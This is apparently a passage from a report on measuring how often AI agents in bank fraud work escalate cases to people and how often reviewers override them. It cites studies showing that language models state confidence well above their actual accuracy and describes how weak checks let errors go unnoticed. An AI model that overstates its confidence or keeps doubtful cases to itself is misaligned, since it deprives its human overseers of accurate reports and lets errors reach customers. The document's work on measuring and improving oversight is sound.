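A bank that wants to know whether its whole process lets too much through should count every escalation. To judge the agent, it has to exclude the cases where the agent had no choice. Suppose a limit on value forced 300 of the 800 escalations and the agent chose the other 500. A person was needed in 90 of the forced cases and 390 of the chosen ones. The overall precision of 60% then combines 30% for the rule with 78% for the agent. Without the forced cases, the agent's recall is 390 out of 758, or about 51%, slightly below the 57% for the whole process.

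This can slightly understate the agent's performance, because the agent might have escalated some of the forced cases anyway. The bank can check by logging the agent's own decision before the rule applies.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three routes to a reviewer: a checkpoint fixed in advance, a request from the agent, and a review started by the orchestrator (the software that coordinates the agents) when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. In this design, the agent's requests also pass through the orchestrator, which decides whether a person sees them. A log of only the cases that reached a person would therefore undercount the agent's requests for help.

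Some evidence from outside banking suggests that the cause of an escalation affects what happens next. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Chats that went to a person because of the agent's technical limits took 19.1% longer than comparable chats handled by people throughout, but the workers could generally make up for the agent's shortcomings. Chats that went to a person when the customer was already upset took 40.8% longer, and the workers were much less able to restore the quality of service. A single escalation rate would count both kinds of handoff together.

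### Weighting by value or harm

A bank can give large overrides more weight by dividing the value of the overridden decisions by the value of all the decisions reviewed. Suppose the 500 checked closures involved £250,000 in total and the 20 reversed ones £5,000. The override rate is then 4% by count and 2% by value. If one of the 20 had been a £25,000 transfer instead of a £250 one, the rate by value would be about 11%. Because a single case can change the weighted rate this much, a bank should show the unweighted rate next to it.

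Measuring errors in money also misses some kinds of harm, such as wrongly freezing an account on the day the rent is due. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, includes a scale that scores violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The average score across tasks with a violation, multiplied by the share of tasks with one, gives a measure of risk. The 20 reversals, of which 12 are low severity, 6 medium and 2 high, have an average score of 0.4, so the risk is 0.4 × 4%, or 1.6%. On this scale, four low-severity errors count as much as one high-severity error. Few banks would accept that if the high-severity error were a payment to someone on a sanctions list, so a bank that uses weights should set its own and keep them fixed between periods.

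### Error rates and calibration

An error rate should be reported with the standard used to judge errors and the stage of the process at which they are counted. If the reviewers' decisions are the standard, and the reviewers are right, the agent was wrong in about 6% of the 10,000 alerts (the same 608 as before). The reviewers corrected 240 of these errors before the agent acted and 20 afterwards, which leaves about 348 wrong closures that nobody has found, or 3.5% of all alerts. The 6% measures the agent's own performance, while the 3.5% is closer to what customers experience. A later fraud report or complaint can show that the reviewers were wrong too, so the log needs the outcome field.

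To measure calibration, a bank groups decisions into bands by the agent's stated confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. The formula that Lassiter and Bent give weights each band by its size:

calibration gap = sum over bands of (decisions in band ÷ all decisions) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence on 600 decisions and gets 93% of them right, and states 80% confidence on another 400 and gets 70% right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052, or about five percentage points. Lassiter and Bent subtract this gap from 1, so a perfectly calibrated agent scores 1 and this one scores 0.948. As with recall, the decisions must include checked closures, because escalated cases will tend to be the ones where the agent was least sure.

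### Similar names in recent papers

Researchers have not settled on common definitions, and some of the names they use are misleading. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a human intervention rate that counts manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks together, so approving a proposal unchanged raises the rate as much as rejecting it. It also defines a version of the rate per step of the agent's work. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines an intervention as any decision by the control software that prevents an action from going ahead immediately and without restrictions, even if no person is involved. *CORA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a phone's screen, defines an "over-intervention rate" that counts every step at which the system calls for a check, whether or not the check was necessary.

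The table applies these definitions to the 10,000 alerts. Each alert counts as one step, and an alert that needed a person counts as an unsafe action.

| Source | Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Systems* | Human intervention rate | Tasks with an approval, correction or rollback ÷ all tasks | 820 ÷ 10,000 = 8.2% |
| *CORA* | Over-intervention rate | Steps with a check ÷ all steps | 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8% |
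| *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* | False intervention rate | Safe actions stopped ÷ all safe actions | 320 ÷ about 9,152 = 3.5% |
| Mavračić | Escalation precision | Escalations later judged warranted ÷ all escalations | 480 ÷ 800 = 60% |

Definitions of precision and recall also vary. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a task lacks information they need. Its precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and its recall is the share of the missing pieces of information that the agent asked about. If an agent asks five questions about one alert, the denominator for precision grows by five, while the denominator for recall doesn't change. A bank that counts cases can't compare its figures directly with these.

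## Reading override and escalation rates together

When reviewers change many of an agent's decisions and the agent hands over few cases, it may need to ask for help more often. Whether it does depends on which decisions the reviewers changed and on how much an error costs.

### When an agent should act alone

As the previous section explained, if reviewers are always right, escalation pays when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of a review. Write p for the agent's chance of being right, c for the cost of a review and L for the cost of an error. The agent should then act alone only when (1 − p) × L < c, which rearranges to

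p > 1 − c/L.

With a $10 review and a $200 error, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 95%.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on classifiers that can decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for a choice between two answers. With the costs above, the agent would release a held payment if the probability that it was genuine was above 95%, block it if the probability was below 5%, and escalate it otherwise. The exact probability matters only near the thresholds, so an agent that reports 99.9% when the true probability is 97% still makes the right choice.

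That version assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but in fraud work they usually don't. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that neither approval nor refusal is a safe default for a doubtful transaction, because automatic refusal harms honest customers and automatic approval defeats the purpose of the check, so low-confidence transactions should go to a person. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $40 and wrongly releasing one costs $200, the agent should block only when the chance of fraud is above 1 − 10/40, or 75%. It would then escalate every payment with a 5% to 75% chance of fraud.

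The threshold should also vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a review cost that can differ by case, and the cost of an error can differ too. The threshold rises to 99.5% if an error would cost $2,000 and falls to 50% if it would cost $20. If a backlog doubles the cost of a review to $20 because customers wait longer, the threshold for a $200 error falls to 90%. A lower escalation rate in a busy week may therefore be the right response.

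Reviewers also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one, and its formula also applies to human reviewers. If the reviewer is right with probability q, and the agent has no work left to do on the case, the threshold becomes q − c/L. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the threshold would fall from 95% to 85%. A bank with weak reviewers should escalate less, though it would probably do better to improve the reviews.

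### Two faults that produce the same rates

An agent can act alone too often because its confidence is too high or because the bank set the threshold too low. Suppose an agent is right in only 85% of the cases where its confidence is just over 95%. It acts alone on these cases, as the 95% threshold allows, but each one costs the bank an expected $30 to save a $10 review.

Override and escalation rates can't separate the two faults. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 held payments. It is right on 99% of the 800 routine ones, 85% of the 150 to new payees, and 60% of the 50 where the evidence conflicts. At the same costs, it should escalate the 150 and the 50. Now compare two agents that escalate only the 50:

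- One has the correct 95% threshold but reports 96% confidence on payments to new payees.
- The other accurately reports 85% confidence on those payments, but the bank has set its threshold at 80%.

Both agents escalate 5% of cases. Reviewers override each agent on 40% of those escalations, and both agents make the same errors on the rest. Either fault costs the bank $3,000, a net loss of $20 on each of the 150 payments. The bank can tell which fault its agent has only by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results.

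*Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in an agent's confidence, whether too high or too low, raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Overconfidence by ten percentage points has the same effect as cutting the threshold from 95% to 85%. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary reviews, which waste at most $10 each, while overconfidence leads the agent to keep cases it should escalate, which can waste up to $190 each, the cost of the error minus the cost of the review it saved.

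The same paper measured the two faults separately in eight language models. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan application or a guest had cancelled a hotel booking. For each case, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. The model made its prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, and treated that level as the model's implicit threshold. They then withheld the accuracy figure and used the escalation rate to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy.

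The implicit thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 91% for four of the models. They did not follow model size or family. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Self-estimated accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The thresholds and self-estimates did not predict each other. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but escalated often, and GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most groups of cases but escalated little.

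Averages hid some of the miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but they were 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments. A bank that checked only the average would have concluded that the model was well calibrated. The loan results are also limited because "right" meant matching the lender's recorded decision, whether or not that decision was good.

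One of the paper's training experiments also suggests that the threshold is easier to fix than a model's estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers trained a small model to work out the expected cost before choosing. It made the correct choice on every loan case when they supplied its accuracy. When they withheld that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly 84% of the time. This fell to between 48% and 68% where an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

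### How well models judge their own chances

Several studies measured this more directly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents worked on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished task and estimated the chance that the work was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, gave a probability for each, and tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty.

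The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Model | Average confidence | Actually right | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
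| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

All four models were badly overconfident, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence was still useful for ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A bank could use confidence scores like these to decide which cases to review first, but not to apply a 95% threshold. The experiment probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model chose the problems and so favoured those where it had overrated its chances.

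After a correction, the coding agents had the opposite combination, good calibration but poor ranking, which is of little use for escalation. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates against the known results, its calibration gap fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But its ability to tell stronger cases from weaker ones remained little better than chance, so rescaling would move most estimates close to the overall success rate of 35%. A bank that applied a 95% threshold to those estimates would escalate nearly everything.

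Asking the second copy to look for bugs also reduced the gap, to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterward, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks.

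Overconfidence is common but not universal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by the one human who took the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newer models, so a bank cannot assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

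An agent's case takes several steps, unlike a multiple-choice question. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how an early slip, such as choosing the wrong tool, can carry through the rest of a task and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. This could happen to a fraud agent that opened the wrong customer's records, since everything afterwards might look consistent. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' data analyses and predicted how often repeating them would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it did not.

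Training can improve an agent's calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results, and its calibration gap in simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent trained this way on bank work might learn that payments to new payees are hard but fail to detect that it had misread a particular one.

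Only the loan applications in these tests were close to a bank's cases, and most of the tasks were much harder than a typical fraud alert. An agent that is right on 98% of its cases can be overconfident by at most two percentage points on average, but all of that overconfidence could fall on a few hard cases, the ones where escalation matters.

### Why better selection can mean more overrides

Suppose a calibrated agent escalates only the cases where its confidence is below 70%. More than 30% of its recommendations on those cases will be wrong, so careful reviewers should override more than 30% of them. That override rate results from the agent correctly escalating the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

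The override rate on escalations can be misleading. The table gives average figures for three ways of escalating the 1,000 payments, again assuming that a review costs $10, an error costs $200 and reviewers catch every mistake.

| What the agent escalates | Escalation rate | Overrides on escalations | Errors in autonomous decisions | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payees and conflicting evidence | 20% | 21% | 1.0% | $3,600 |
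| Conflicting evidence only | 5% | 40% | 3.2% | $6,600 |
| 50 payments at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | $10,100 |

The agent that escalates at random has the lowest override rate and the highest cost. The cases it escalates are no harder than the ones it handles itself, so reviewers rarely disagree with it, and nearly all its mistakes are in cases it doesn't escalate.

The agent that escalates only conflicting evidence has many overrides and few escalations, and at these costs it is too aggressive. But if an error cost $40, the threshold would fall to 75%. Letting the agent handle a payment to a new payee without review would then cost $6 in expected errors, less than the $10 review, so the agent would be right to escalate only the 50 cases with conflicting evidence. Its escalation rate would still be 5% and its override rate 40%. A bank therefore can't tell from the two rates alone whether an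 agent is too aggressive, because neither reflects what an error costs.

Overrides of decisions that the agent did not escalate are stronger evidence, because the agent chose to handle those cases alone. Under Chow's rule, each decision the agent keeps should have a chance of error below c/L, which is 5% when a review costs $10 and an error costs $200. If reviewers recheck a random sample of these decisions and find clearly more than 5% wrong, the agent must have kept some cases that it should have escalated.

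An overall error rate below 5% can hide a much higher rate for one type of payment. In the table's middle row, only 3.2% of autonomous decisions are wrong, but these include 150 payments to new payees, and 15% of those are wrong. The bank would see this only if it split the results by type of payment or by stated confidence. The most informative decisions are those just above the threshold, where about 5% should be wrong. If 15% are wrong, the agent is escalating too few of them. Escalations just below the threshold show whether the agent is too cautious. If reviewers change only 1% of them, most of those reviews cost more than they save.

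Escalations that a rule forces can also provide evidence about the agent's judgement. For example, a £500 limit might send a £4,800 payment to an analyst, who refuses it. If the log shows that the agent would have released the payment on its own, the override counts against its judgement just as an override of an autonomous decision would. The bank gets this evidence without paying for extra reviews, but only for payments above the limit.

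In the previous section's month of 10,000 fraud alerts, most of the overrides came from escalated cases, so the 8% escalation rate and 20% combined override rate do not by themselves show that the agent acted alone too readily. Reviewers reversed only 4% of the closed alerts they rechecked, though the margin of error extended above 5%. If c/L were 5%, the bank could not tell from that average whether the rate for all closed alerts was above or below c/L.

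### The four combinations of high and low rates

The table below covers all four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to the bank's own earlier figures for the same work. The override rate is the share of all reviewed decisions that reviewers changed.

| Overrides and escalations | Agent or threshold | Case mix or policy change | Reviewers | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
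| Many overrides, few escalations | Confidence too high; threshold too low; or good selection of a few hard cases | A new kind of hard case that the agent does not recognise; a higher approval limit, so fewer forced escalations | Stricter than before, or counting rewording as an override | Recheck a random sample of autonomous decisions and compare the errors with c/L, by case type and confidence |
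| Many overrides, many escalations | A weak agent that recognises its own doubtful cases | Harder cases; a new policy missing from the agent's instructions | Applying a different standard from the agent's | Rerun the agent on old cases with known answers; if it does as well as before, look at the new cases, the policy and the reviewers |
| Few overrides, few escalations | A good agent, or one whose errors sit in decisions nobody checks | Easier cases, or new ones that old escalation rules miss | Approving without checking | Have experienced staff work a sample of closed cases from scratch; give reviewers cases with known answers |
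| Few overrides, many escalations | Confidence too low; threshold too high | A lower approval limit; or costly errors that justify reviewing even likely successes | Too busy to disagree | Separate forced from chosen escalations; compare overrides just below the threshold with c/L; test reviewers as above |

Low override and escalation rates together deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because everyone involved would like them to be good news. Prove AI, a company that sells software for auditing AI, discusses the example of reconciliation, where a system clears the records that match and sends exceptions to staff under rules written when it went live. Later the bank acquires another business, or a payment network changes how it fills in a reference field. If the old rules do not cover the new problems, the escalation rate falls and the queue gets shorter, as they would if matching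 had improved. Few later corrections would also be weak evidence that matching had improved, because reconciliation errors can take a long time to surface.

Prove AI also recommends having experienced staff check a sample of cleared items. It admits that this is hard to justify in a budget, since it takes up the scarcest staff and usually finds nothing. A cheaper but weaker check is to track which kinds of cases the system escalates. If the same few rules account for a growing share of the queue while the business is changing, the rules are probably missing cases that should be escalated. Prove AI sells a product for this problem and so has an interest in making it look serious, but the argument holds whether or not a bank uses the product.

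A stricter model setting can raise the escalation rate, as a lower approval limit does. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) used a method that gives each transaction every label it can't rule out at a chosen error level. A transaction with both possible labels is ambiguous and would go to a person. Nearly every transaction received a single label at an error level of 10%, but at 1%, one of the three models left both labels on 30% of transactions.

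The cause of each escalation, which the log should already record, helps to reveal such changes. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed*, a practitioner's blog post, distinguishes cases that policy reserves for people, cases the agent tried and could not finish, and cases it refused on safety grounds. Policy escalations should stay steady from one version of the agent to the next, so a change in them points to a fault in the routing. The post adds a fourth group, customers who give up on the agent and contact a person through another channel, whom an escalation count would miss. In a bank, some of these customers would appear only in the telephone records.

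When the rates appear on a dashboard about the agent, it is easy to forget that reviewers also affect them, as the table shows. Deloitte, a consultancy, lists override rates among the indicators that a bank's oversight of AI is substantive. By that measure, a fall in overrides may mean staff have stopped challenging the agent.

### A target band for escalation

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes keeping the escalation rate within a target band. She treats a rate below the band as a sign that consequential actions are going ahead without review, and a rate above it as a sign that the agent is exhausting the people who approve its requests. She gives no figures because the right rate depends on the organisation's policy and the threats it faces.

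A band has some support in theory. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which the paper considers impossible in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. The paper instead limits the rate at which the system declines to decide. A bank could do something similar by working out how many cases its staff can review properly and sending them that many, starting with those where the agent is least confident. The agent's confidence estimates would have to rank cases well, but they would not have to be calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the geometry problems would have been of some use here even though they were far too high.

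Escalating a fixed share of cases ignores how many need a person on a given day. If staff can review 10% of cases and a new fraud makes 20% doubtful, half the doubtful cases go through without review. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) treats setting such thresholds as a trade-off among missed problems, false alarms, detection delays and reviewer workload, so a band based only on workload leaves out three of the four factors.

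Published ranges for escalation rates are a poor substitute for the bank's own. tianpan.co reports that healthy platforms escalate between 15% and 30% of cases, depending on the complexity of the task. The post lists several vendors of customer-service AI among its references but gives no source for the range. In the month of 10,000 fraud alerts, about 848 needed a person. To reach even 15%, the agent would have had to escalate at least 650 alerts that did not need one.

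A bank that wants to judge an agent by its escalation rate should apply the band only to escalations the agent chose, not to forced ones. One of Tallam's examples is a bank agent that answers questions about accounts and makes transfers. Every transfer must go to a person before it happens, because the bank can't silently reverse an executed payment. If 200 of 1,000 requests are for transfers, the escalation rate is at least 20%, and if that rises to 300 the next month, the rate is at least 30%. A band on the total would mostly reflect how often customers want to move money.

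Even then, using one band for all kinds of case can cause false alarms and hide real changes. Suppose an agent chooses to escalate 2% of routine payments, 15% of payments to new payees and 40% of payments flagged as unusual. In a month with 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 of these payments respectively, it escalates 840, or 8.4%, which is inside a band of 7% to 10%. The next month there are 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000. If the agent behaves exactly as before, its rate rises to 12.2%, outside the band. If it instead becomes careless and escalates only 21% of unusual payments, the rate stays at 8.4% and doesn't prompt a review. A separate band for each kind of payment would avoid both problems.

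## How far a reviewer's override can be trusted

An override records that a reviewer disagreed with the agent, and either of them may have been wrong. A reviewer who accepts a proposal may also have missed a mistake. Most of the calculations so far assumed perfect reviewers. To drop that assumption, a bank needs to know how many of the agent's errors its reviewers catch and how many of the agent's correct decisions they change.

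### Correcting the override rate

Let e be the agent's error rate on the decisions reviewed, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. Both kinds of change count as overrides, so

observed override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Writing o for the observed override rate and solving for e gives

e = (o − f) ÷ (d − f).

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

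In a hypothetical example, two teams review different agents, and each team checks 10,000 decisions and overrides 4% of them. The table is based on the assumption that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught (d) | 60% | 90% |
| Share of correct decisions wrongly changed (f) | 1% | 3% |
| Agent's error rate (e) | 5.1% | 1.1% |
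| Errors corrected | 305 | 103 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | 297 |
| Errors missed | 203 | 11 |
| Errors left after review | 298 | 308 |

The two teams have the same override rate, although one team's agent made about 508 errors and the other's made about 115. Team B catches nearly every error, but it also wrongly changes 3% of its agent's correct proposals. Because that agent is usually right, Team B spoils almost three decisions for every one it corrects, and the bank would have fewer errors if it accepted the agent's proposals without review. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors Team B catches cost more than about three times as much as the ones it introduces, as they might if it stops large frauds and briefly delays honest payments.

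The estimate is more sensitive to f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, than to d, the share of errors they catch. If Team A's f were 2% instead of 1%, its agent's estimated error rate would fall from 5.1% to 3.4%. Raising d from 60% to 70% would lower it only to 4.3%. A bank that tests only whether its reviewers catch errors therefore doesn't measure f, the more important number.

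This matters most when the override rate is low. In the month of 10,000 fraud alerts, reviewers changed 30% of the agent's recommendations on escalated cases and 4% of the closures they rechecked. If they caught 80% of errors, a rise in f from 1% to 3% would lower the estimated error rate from 37% to 35% for escalated cases and from 3.8% to 1.3% for closures. The bank should measure d and f separately for the two groups, because reviewers probably look harder at cases marked as doubtful.

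The formula fails if reviewers change right and wrong decisions equally often, because their overrides then carry no information about errors. An override rate below f gives a negative estimate, which means the bank measured f badly, measured it on different cases, or had too few cases.

An experiment with fraud analysts gives some idea of realistic values. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three professional analysts judged past card transactions at a large online merchant. The transactions came from the middle band of risk scores, where the merchant's model was unsure, and 15% were fraudulent. When shown the score, the analysts declined 49% of the fraudulent transactions and 12% of the genuine ones.

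No agent took part, but the results can stand in for reviews of an agent that proposed to approve everything. Such an agent would have an error rate of 15%, and the analysts would have overridden it on the 17% of transactions they declined. The two figures are close only by luck, since about 58% of the declined transactions were genuine and the analysts let through about half of the frauds. The correction gives an error rate of about 13%, also close to the truth. Unlike the raw override rate, it would still work if the share of fraud changed, provided the analysts caught the same share of frauds and wrongly declined the same share of genuine transactions as before. The 49% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, because the analysts saw only about 75 frauds under these conditions.

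### Measuring what reviewers catch and what they spoil

The most direct way to measure d and f is to mix seeded cases, which are test cases with known right answers, in with real ones. A bank might take old alerts whose outcomes it knows, change the dates, attach a proposal to each and put them in the normal queue, with a block to stop any real money moving. Seeded cases with a wrong proposal measure d, and those with a right proposal measure f.

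The known answer may be wrong. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) reports that AI models passed a safety test only because of an error in the test data, which was found by running a simple rule on the same cases. Such errors could also distort a test of reviewers. If 2 of 200 supposedly correct proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would change both and appear to have an f of 1%. Running a simple rule over the seeded cases first is an easy check. The models also let through about 2% of the listed people whom the rule escalated, and the paper concludes that people need to review the alerts a model dismisses, not those it escalates. Seeded errors for sanctions work should therefore include many wrong dismissals.

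Seeding also increases the number of errors reviewers see, which may make them more suspicious than usual. An analyst who handles 200 cases a week from an agent with a 2% error rate sees about four errors, and adding ten seeded errors more than triples that number. In an earlier experiment at the same online merchant, half the transactions were fraudulent, and analysts who saw the model's score were much less accurate than those who saw only the transaction data. With fraud at its actual 15%, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts who saw the score were more accurate. They had also changed several other parts of the design, so the share of fraud may explain only some of the difference.

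Most of the errors a bank knows how to seed are ones it has already learned to recognise, so its estimate of d is probably too high. Some seeded cases are harder than real ones, though, because there is no customer to ring, which is how the analyst uncovered the fraud in the £4,800 case.

Finally, measuring f precisely takes many cases. If reviewers wrongly change 2 of 200 correct proposals, the estimate of f is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. For Team A, that would put the agent's error rate between 0.7% and 6.5%, even if d and the override rate were known exactly.

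In a blind second review, another reviewer works a real case without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. A senior colleague settles any disagreement. This method needs no invented cases, and the second reviewer can make telephone calls. If second reviews turn up 40 confirmed errors by the agent and the first reviewers had caught 24 of them, the estimate of d is 60%. The true d is probably lower, because the 40 exclude errors that both reviewers missed, and reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things.

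Second reviews are also expensive. In The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of MongoDB, a database company, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent. Few banks would pay for a second review of every case, so most would have to review only a sample.

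A bank can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, and then let them revise it. Comparing the share of the agent's errors that reviewers avoid on their own with the share they catch in ordinary review measures automation bias. If analysts working alone would reach the right answer on 80% of the cases that the agent gets wrong, but catch only 60% of those errors when they see its proposal first, then seeing the proposal first reduces their corrections by a quarter.

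There is good evidence that a visible recommendation changes decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which American bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for a decision, rather than to judges no longer paying attention. An analyst may likewise find it easier to defend a release that the agent recommended, and training her to concentrate would not remove that incentive.

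Asking for a decision first also has drawbacks. It gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people may stick to an answer once they have given it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. This could reflect stubbornness, or most of the predictions may already have agreed with the advice.

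### Review time as a measure of care

Singapore's framework recommends tracking review time, which is much easier to collect than d or f but is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers work. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts the risk score, the average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51, yet accuracy rose from 77% to 82% and the share of frauds caught hardly changed. Part of the time saving came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% of transactions to 2.2%.

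Explanations of the score slowed the analysts by 6 to 16 seconds on average and made them more confident, but did not significantly improve any measure of performance. One of the three analysts was much faster than the other two but lost the merchant about as much money through wrong decisions as they did. A bank that used review time to identify careless staff would probably have picked out that analyst.

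A large number of four-second approvals is good evidence that a reviewer isn't reading the files, because nobody can read a year of transactions in four seconds. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the case open during lunch.

### High override rates in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with people overruling software. When a doctor enters a prescription, the system may warn of an allergy, an unsafe dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can override the warning. The nearest equivalent in a bank is an analyst who releases a payment that the agent recommended holding.

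*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2019. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians and pharmacists who later checked the records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations, the range was 0% to 95%. A 90% override rate could therefore mean that a hospital's alerts are useless or that its doctors are careless.

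Two studies of how clinicians respond to software alerts show that neither overriding an alert nor accepting it proves whether the alert was right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used alerts from 2009 to 2011 and sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, so even these clinicians were usually right, but the other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 and found only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of those 182, or 85%, were irrelevant too. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, which makes the system look worse than it was overall. Even so,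 the results show that acceptance is weak evidence that the software was right.

Too many poor alerts can also harm reviewers' judgement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, describes how overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss the alerts that matter. In a bank's approval queue, accepting the proposal is usually the quickest way to finish a case, so reviewers could develop a habit of accepting instead, which would lower override rates. In an invented example from Deloitte, a lending team's overrides fall sharply over eighteen months because analysts have stopped questioning the model, even though its accuracy has not changed.

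### Good and bad reviewers can have the same override rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

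Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random. The defendants whom lenient judges released show roughly what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar people. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness alone didn't make a judge look better or worse.

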